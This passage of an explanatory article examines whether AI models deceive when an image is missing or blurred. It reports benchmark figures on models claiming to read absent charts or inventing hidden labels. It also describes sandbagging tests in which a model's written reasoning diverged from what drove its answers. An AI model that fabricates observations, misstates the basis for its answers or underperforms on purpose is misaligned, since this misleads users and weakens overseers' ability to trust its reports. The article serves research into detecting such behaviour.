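| Missing charts, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Some prompts had instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to mention that the chart was missing. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. This explains the gap of about 35 points between GPT-5.2's two rates, but not the 20-point rise in the lenient version. GPT-5.1 also did no worse under the strict format than under the lenient one.

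It is debatable whether a bare "7" is deceptive by OpenAI's own definition, since it doesn't describe any reasoning or action. For this model, the card describes the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer at all. An attempted answer can be a false claim to have read the chart, or a guess by a model whose instructions didn't allow it to warn anyone. A guess is still a problem in practice, because software that collects numbers from charts uses this kind of instruction and would store the invented number alongside the real ones.

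The last row of the table is a reason not to rely on averages over ordinary use. Deception in ChatGPT traffic fell by nearly 80% while answers about missing charts became much more common, presumably because few users ask about a chart and forget to attach it. OpenAI ran its deception evaluations for GPT-5.4 on representative prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar evaluation, in which some kinds of deception were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. Fabricated facts seemed to increase, though OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false positives. These figures help estimate how often users encounter deception, but they can't show what a model does when a scan fails to upload.

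### Which models mention the missing image

*Science Edge Evaluation* reports results for newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. In its November 2026 version, the overall acknowledgement rate is 9.2% across 31,248 responses to questions about laboratory data, but individual rates vary enormously.

| Model | Pointed out the missing image and gave no answer | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without |
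|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% | 53.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 44.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% | 30.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 54.9% | 31.4% |

Three models produced 57% of acknowledgements. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, at zero. OpenAI's models seem to have improved within a year, from 13% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 48% for the two GPT-6 models, although the paper doesn't establish why.

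These rates don't measure honesty. The prompt asked for an answer, so a model that gave one was doing what the user requested. A response also counted as an acknowledgement only if it withheld a concrete answer. "The image is missing, but my best guess is B" therefore went into the same category as "the gel clearly shows B", although the first is candid. The true share of responses that mentioned the missing image is probably above 9.2%, but these figures don't show by how much. The paper notes that a response without an acknowledgement isn't necessarily a hallucination, because the text contains clues.

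Those clues help models guess correctly. Reviewers had removed or revised questions they thought could be answered from the text alone, but the models still got 21% right without images, compared with about 36% with them. The scoring also counts a withheld answer as wrong, so Gemini 4 Argon finished well ahead of GPT-6 Astra without images even though the two were nearly level with images. If developers trained models on scores like these, they would be teaching them to answer even when they lack the evidence.

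### Blurred labels and false captions

Most real images fall somewhere between perfect and absent. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested such cases by blurring one element at a time in 250 charts from scientific papers. They separated elements that a reader could work out from the rest of the chart, such as a number on a regular axis, from elements that nobody could recover. For the second kind, the right response is to admit that the label is unreadable. This distinction matters for the argument about blurred bananas because it separates good use of context from invention.

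GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described intact charts about equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100. When asked directly about an unrecoverable element, Gemini expressed uncertainty 71% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 8%. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases, so a few of its responses presumably did both. In one chart the hidden label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart.

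GPT-5.2 could sometimes detect the blurring, since it mentioned the problem 23% of the time when it had to describe the whole chart instead of answering a question about the blurred part. Oamen and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness leads models to respond to a direct question as if it demanded a definite answer. That fits OpenAI's finding about strict formats, although the chart study can't test the role of training.

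When GPT-5.2 guessed about recoverable elements, it was right 59% of the time, and Gemini was right 66% of the time. Across the eight models, guesses about unrecoverable elements were right only 5–14% of the time. A blanket rule against answering from context would therefore rule out many correct answers. But the study counts a correct inference as correct whether or not the model labels it as an inference, so the results don't show how often the models were honest about the basis for these answers.

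Misleading text was a separate problem. Some questions assumed something false, such as a benchmark line that wasn't in the chart. On three kinds of trick question, Gemini's average resistance was 0.91 and GPT-5.2's was 0.81, where 1 means always rejecting the trick. When the researchers put two or three false claims into a chart's caption, both models described what the chart showed instead of the false claim 89% of the time. A much smaller model, Phi-4 Multimodal, did so only 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 therefore resisted false captions about as well as Gemini, even though it was far more likely to invent a hidden label.

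*Science Edge Evaluation* also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it acknowledged the missing image in 1.3% of responses. It was among the least candid of the 28 models in that study, though it was the most candid of eight in the other. The tasks differ, since a visible blur is easy to notice, and *Science Edge Evaluation* did not count acknowledgements that came with a guess. Even so, a gap this wide is a good reason not to call any model honest or dishonest about images from one test.

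### What a causal score can contradict

"The scan shows no fracture" implies that a different scan could have led to a different answer. A tester can check this by substituting a scan with an obvious fracture. If the model still writes that the scan shows no fracture, and it can detect such fractures when it does use the scan, then its claim to have relied on the scan is false. This is the most useful contribution of causal tests to the question of honesty, because the model's explanation may look the same whether or not it used the scan.

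Merely removing the scan is a weaker test. The output may stay the same because the image supported the answer the model would give from its language priors alone. Asadi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that systems whose outputs don't shift when the image disappears are by definition not grounding their reasoning in it.

Separating the routes by which an image affects the answer can expose a subtler falsehood. In the pneumonia example, replacing the whole image would change the answer, so the model would seem to have relied on the scan as it claimed. Erasing only the hospital marker would show that the answer depended on the marker rather than the cloudy patch. To check an explanation, a tester has to alter the evidence it cites.

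The scores describe what caused an answer, but honesty also depends on what the speaker takes the cause to be, and none of this shows how the model represents the basis for its answers. A score near zero fits three kinds of model equally well: one that represents its answer as a guess but hides this, one that mistakes its guess for an observation, and one like the text-only X-ray system, which cannot distinguish the two. Only the first is deceptive in the ordinary sense. People, too, are often sincerely wrong about why they chose something.

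### What would count as evidence of dishonesty

A reasonable first test is to ask a model the same question twice without an image, once on its own and once followed by "Was an image attached?" If the model reliably answers "no" to the follow-up but describes an image when asked the question alone, it had the information that no image was attached and failed to use it. This would resemble the displayed colours that models encode but don't follow. It would be clearer evidence of negligence than of deceit, since the model may check for an image only when the follow-up question prompts it to.

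Researchers could get better evidence by training a model to rely on the image for a known share of questions, but not to explain which ones, and then asking it for the basis of each answer. If its reports on new questions matched its actual reliance on the image, it would have some access to the basis of its answers. A false report in another setting would start to look like concealment only if the model had this access. If the reports were no better than chance, "as the scan shows" would be just a phrase the model had picked up from its training data.

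The model's internal states could then provide a more direct test. Classifiers like those of Ben-Levi and colleagues can find information that the model never uses, so the researcher would have to change the relevant state and observe the result. Suppose that one direction in the vectors controlled the stated basis separately from the answer, so that altering it switched the model from "the scan shows no fracture" to "I'd guess no fracture". If that direction also tracked the model's real reliance on the scan, and the model still wrote "the scan shows" when the direction indicated a guess, the case for dishonesty would be strong.

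Written reasoning is the easiest source of evidence about a model's honesty to use, where developers can read it. If a model's reasoning includes "there is no chart attached, so I'll pick a plausible number" and its answer to the user is "the chart shows 7", its behaviour meets OpenAI's definition of deception. The evidence would be even stronger if the missing chart came up in the model's private reasoning every time, but in its answers only when the instructions rewarded candour.

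However, written reasoning that shows no sign of deception doesn't prove that a model is honest. In April 2026, OpenAI added a study of GPT-5.2's written reasoning to that model's system card. In tests of deliberate underperformance, the model sometimes wrote clearly that it should not use a hint, yet the hint still made a wrong answer more likely. In tests of memory, the model often cited a hint in its reasoning and seemed to use it, but the graders found no effect on the final answer. A tester who suspects that a model only pretended to read a scan therefore needs to compare its reasoning with what happens to its answer when someone changes the scan.
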